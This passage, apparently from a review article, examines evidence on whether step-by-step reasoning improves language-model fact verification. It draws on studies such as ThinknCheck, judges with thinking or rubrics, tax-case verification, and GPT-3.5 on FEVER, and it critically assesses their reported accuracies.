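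Serafeimidi tested eight prompt styles without hints on the 350 numerical claims and on 150 multi-fact claims from HoVer. On the numerical claims, GPT-4o-mini was most accurate (69.4%) when it first classified how the evidence related to the claim. Both models were least accurate with a version of FOLK, which splits the claim into predicates and questions (54.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.7% for Llama).

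The low scores may be due less to splitting than to missing evidence. The best prompt and the FOLK prompt both used two model calls, but the best one supplied the evidence again in the second call. The FOLK template passed on only the information extracted in the first call, so the second call lacked anything the questions had missed.

On HoVer, both models were most accurate with worked examples, at 65.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 63.3% for Llama. Llama's accuracy fell to 43.3% with FOLK and to 38% when the prompt asked for three arguments for the claim and three against. Llama often failed to follow the required format when the instructions were complicated, which probably accounts for some of this drop.

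The thesis also included a chain-of-thought prompt, but its template put the label before the explanation. A model that followed the template wrote its reasoning too late to affect the label.

Asking a model for reasoning can improve its answer even when the reasoning comes afterwards. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Across ten open models, this beat an ordinary direct answer in 83% of the comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on problems from the AMC 8, a school maths contest, but only from 65.3% to 66.5% on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. The models had written no reasoning before they answered, so the gain came from the instruction. Wei and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from reasoning placed after the answer, so newer models may respond differently. Sin and colleagues did not test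 claim verification, but their results suggest that a gain from "think step by step" need not come from the steps.

### Training a small verifier to reason

Prompting a very small model to reason can make its labels worse. Rao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with one billion parameters on LLM-AggreFact, and then trained two versions of it. One learned to write a short rationale before the label, and the other learned from the same examples without the rationales. GPT-4o-mini had written the rationales, and the researchers kept the 24,100 whose label agreed with the data set's. The balanced accuracies were:

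| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, direct answer | 55.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 3 1B, step-by-step prompt | 51.4% | not reported |
| Trained on labels only | 57.5% | 21.7% |
| ThinknCheck (trained on rationales and labels) | 78.1% | 64.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B (no written reasoning) | 77.4% | 50.0% |

The 20.6-point gap between the two trained versions may overstate the benefit of written reasoning, because the version trained on labels is suspiciously weak. Training on roughly 19,000 of these examples improved it by only 1.8 points over the untrained model. By contrast, the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck, a smaller model, reached 72.6% on most of the same benchmark while outputting only a score.

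The 21.7% on SciFact is even harder to explain. Always giving the same label would score 50%, and reversing every answer would turn 21.7% into 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's score. A result so far below chance suggests a technical fault, such as swapped labels or unreadable answers that counted as wrong. Rao and colleagues treat it as confirmation that reasoning helps the model generalise, but it can't support that conclusion until someone explains it. MiniCheck's 50.0% is also what a constant answer would score, so ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead over it on SciFact means less than it seems to.

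ThinknCheck leads MiniCheck by only 0.7 points on LLM-AggreFact, and it was trained on the development portion of that benchmark, while MiniCheck was trained on synthetic data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that writing out the reasoning gives better labels. ThinknCheck is one seventh the size of MiniCheck, though, so a much smaller model can match MiniCheck and also provide an explanation.

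Across ten groups of ThinknCheck's rationales sorted by length, balanced accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The model accepted claims too readily when its rationales were very short, often because the claims shared words with the document, and it rejected too many supported claims when its rationales were very long. Length may not cause these errors, since difficult claims tend to produce longer rationales.

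Further reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format and the right label did not fix the reasoning either. The resulting model scored 74.2% and tended to accept any claim that reused the document's phrases.

### Labels that depend on a policy

Before fact-checkers verify a claim, they decide whether it is worth checking. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) defines a check-worthy claim as one that is factual and of interest to society. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on an organisation's priorities, which step-by-step reasoning about Curie's life cannot determine.

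Trained classifiers have an advantage here because they learn the priorities from examples. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models have consistently beaten prompted language models in CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks that includes finding claims worth checking. It also reports that language models prompted with the annotators' guidelines matched fine-tuned models on most data sets. These results are only indirect evidence about step-by-step reasoning, because they compare training with prompting rather than reasoning with direct answers. They suggest that stating the criteria can make up for much of the missing training.

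Training a model to reason may even move it away from everyday judgements. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested inferences for which formal validity and ordinary acceptability can differ. For instance, "It is raining, so it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is logically valid but would sound odd to most people. Reasoning models matched everyday judgements much less often when the two standards disagreed than when they agreed. Standard models with chain-of-thought prompts often did better than reasoning models built from the same base, so the written steps alone probably did not cause the drop. Political ratings such as Half True rely on everyday judgements about what a statement suggests.

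A study of models as judges separates the two kinds of task unusually well. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with thinking switched on or off in the same model. They also tried adding a rubric, a written list of criteria, with thinking off. The results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, were:

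| Type of response | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points, mostly through gains on the reasoning problems and the difficult chats. On safety, where the right choice depends on a policy about what a model should refuse, the rubric helped three times as much as thinking. The difference was sharper for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose safety score stayed almost unchanged at 71.7% with thinking but rose to 84.5% with the rubric. The smallest model did no better than chance on safety with either method, so a judge needs some basic ability before a rubric can help.

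Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the judge chose the same response 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. A fact-checker that compares conflicting sources might benefit in the same way, though they did not test one.

### Calculations and claims with several facts

The wider evidence on chain-of-thought fits this division. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reviewed published results and tested 14 models on 20 data sets. Chain-of-thought brought large gains on mathematics and logic but much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as those using chain-of-thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, reports that chain-of-thought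 can have little effect on accuracy or lower it.

Most verification benchmarks contain few claims that should benefit from step-by-step reasoning. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed 24,100 reasoning traces from the nine data sets in LLM-AggreFact. Most claims required only finding the relevant statement in the source, and few required arithmetic or combining several sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the traces, and another model might have used other strategies. But if the pattern holds, an average over these data sets will understate how much reasoning helps with harder claims. The pattern also fits Eliav and colleagues' finding that a guided chain helped most when it made the model point to a passage.

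Claims that need a calculation are the clearest candidates for reasoning. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, four of the model's abstentions came from skipping a step, such as dividing two numbers in the evidence to check a percentage. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check solutions to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Asking for the reasoning first raised its accuracy from 87% to 99%. They found much smaller improvements on their other puzzles and planning problems, although the checks there were also fairly simple.

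Reasoning helps with a calculation only if the model can do the arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them with a plausible wrong answer. ThinknCheck wrote out its reasoning but classified only 52.2% of the claims correctly, hardly better than guessing. A version with extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims reached 61.0%.

Stronger models do far better with long calculations, but they can still miss faults in the information they receive. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on 91 tax cases. The four that reasoned step by step were much more accurate than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet, which answered directly in this test, though differences between the models could explain part of the gap. When the researchers inserted contradictions into the cases, the two direct-answer models declined to answer only 7.4% and 43.2% of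 them. Adding a separate call to check only whether the facts were consistent raised these figures to 70.7% and 78.4%. This call required a label and no calculation, so the improvement came from posing a different question rather than from adding steps towards the same answer.

Two studies from 2026 compared the same models with thinking on and off as they looked for hallucinations, and both found that thinking helped. In *AgentHallu* (2026), which uses records of AI agents' work, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's F1 from 51.8 to 58.6. Finding the step where the hallucination arose remained difficult, with accuracy rising only from 21.2% to 23.5%. Qiu and colleagues found that thinking helped Qwen3 models locate and correct errors. On one of their two data sets, it raised recall and made the models answer "uncertain" less often. Recall would also rise if the models flagged errors more readily,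 so part of that gain may come with more false alarms.

The evidence that reasoning makes models less factual is also weak. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison in which an intervention both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability.

The largest gain on ordinary factual claims comes from an old model. Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task*, tested GPT-3.5 on nearly 20,000 FEVER claims, without giving it any documents. Its accuracy with different prompts was:

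| Prompt | All claims | Supported and refuted claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three labels | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Give evidence, then choose | 53.0% | 68.8% |
| Write and answer five questions, then choose | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Answer true or false, without questions | not tested | 80.3% |

The three labels were equally common, so these figures also give the model's accuracy on claims labelled "not enough info". It got about 46% of them right with the plain prompt and 45% with the questions, but only 21% when it had to give evidence first. Having to produce evidence from memory apparently led the model to decide claims that it should have left open.

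The questions avoided that problem and greatly improved the other verdicts. This guided chain probably succeeded because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia and the model already knew many of the facts. But the true-or-false prompt reached 80.3% without any questions, so much of the chain's advantage over the plain prompt may have come from abstaining less on claims that the model could already judge.

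Chakraborty and colleagues also read 200 of the remaining errors. In 48% of them, the model had answered and labelled all five of its questions correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. One claim was that the film *Heaven Can Wait* came out after *Here Comes Mr. Jordan*. The model correctly dated the films to 1943 and 1941, but then labelled the claim refuted. Only 16% of the errors came mainly from a false fact in the model's answers.
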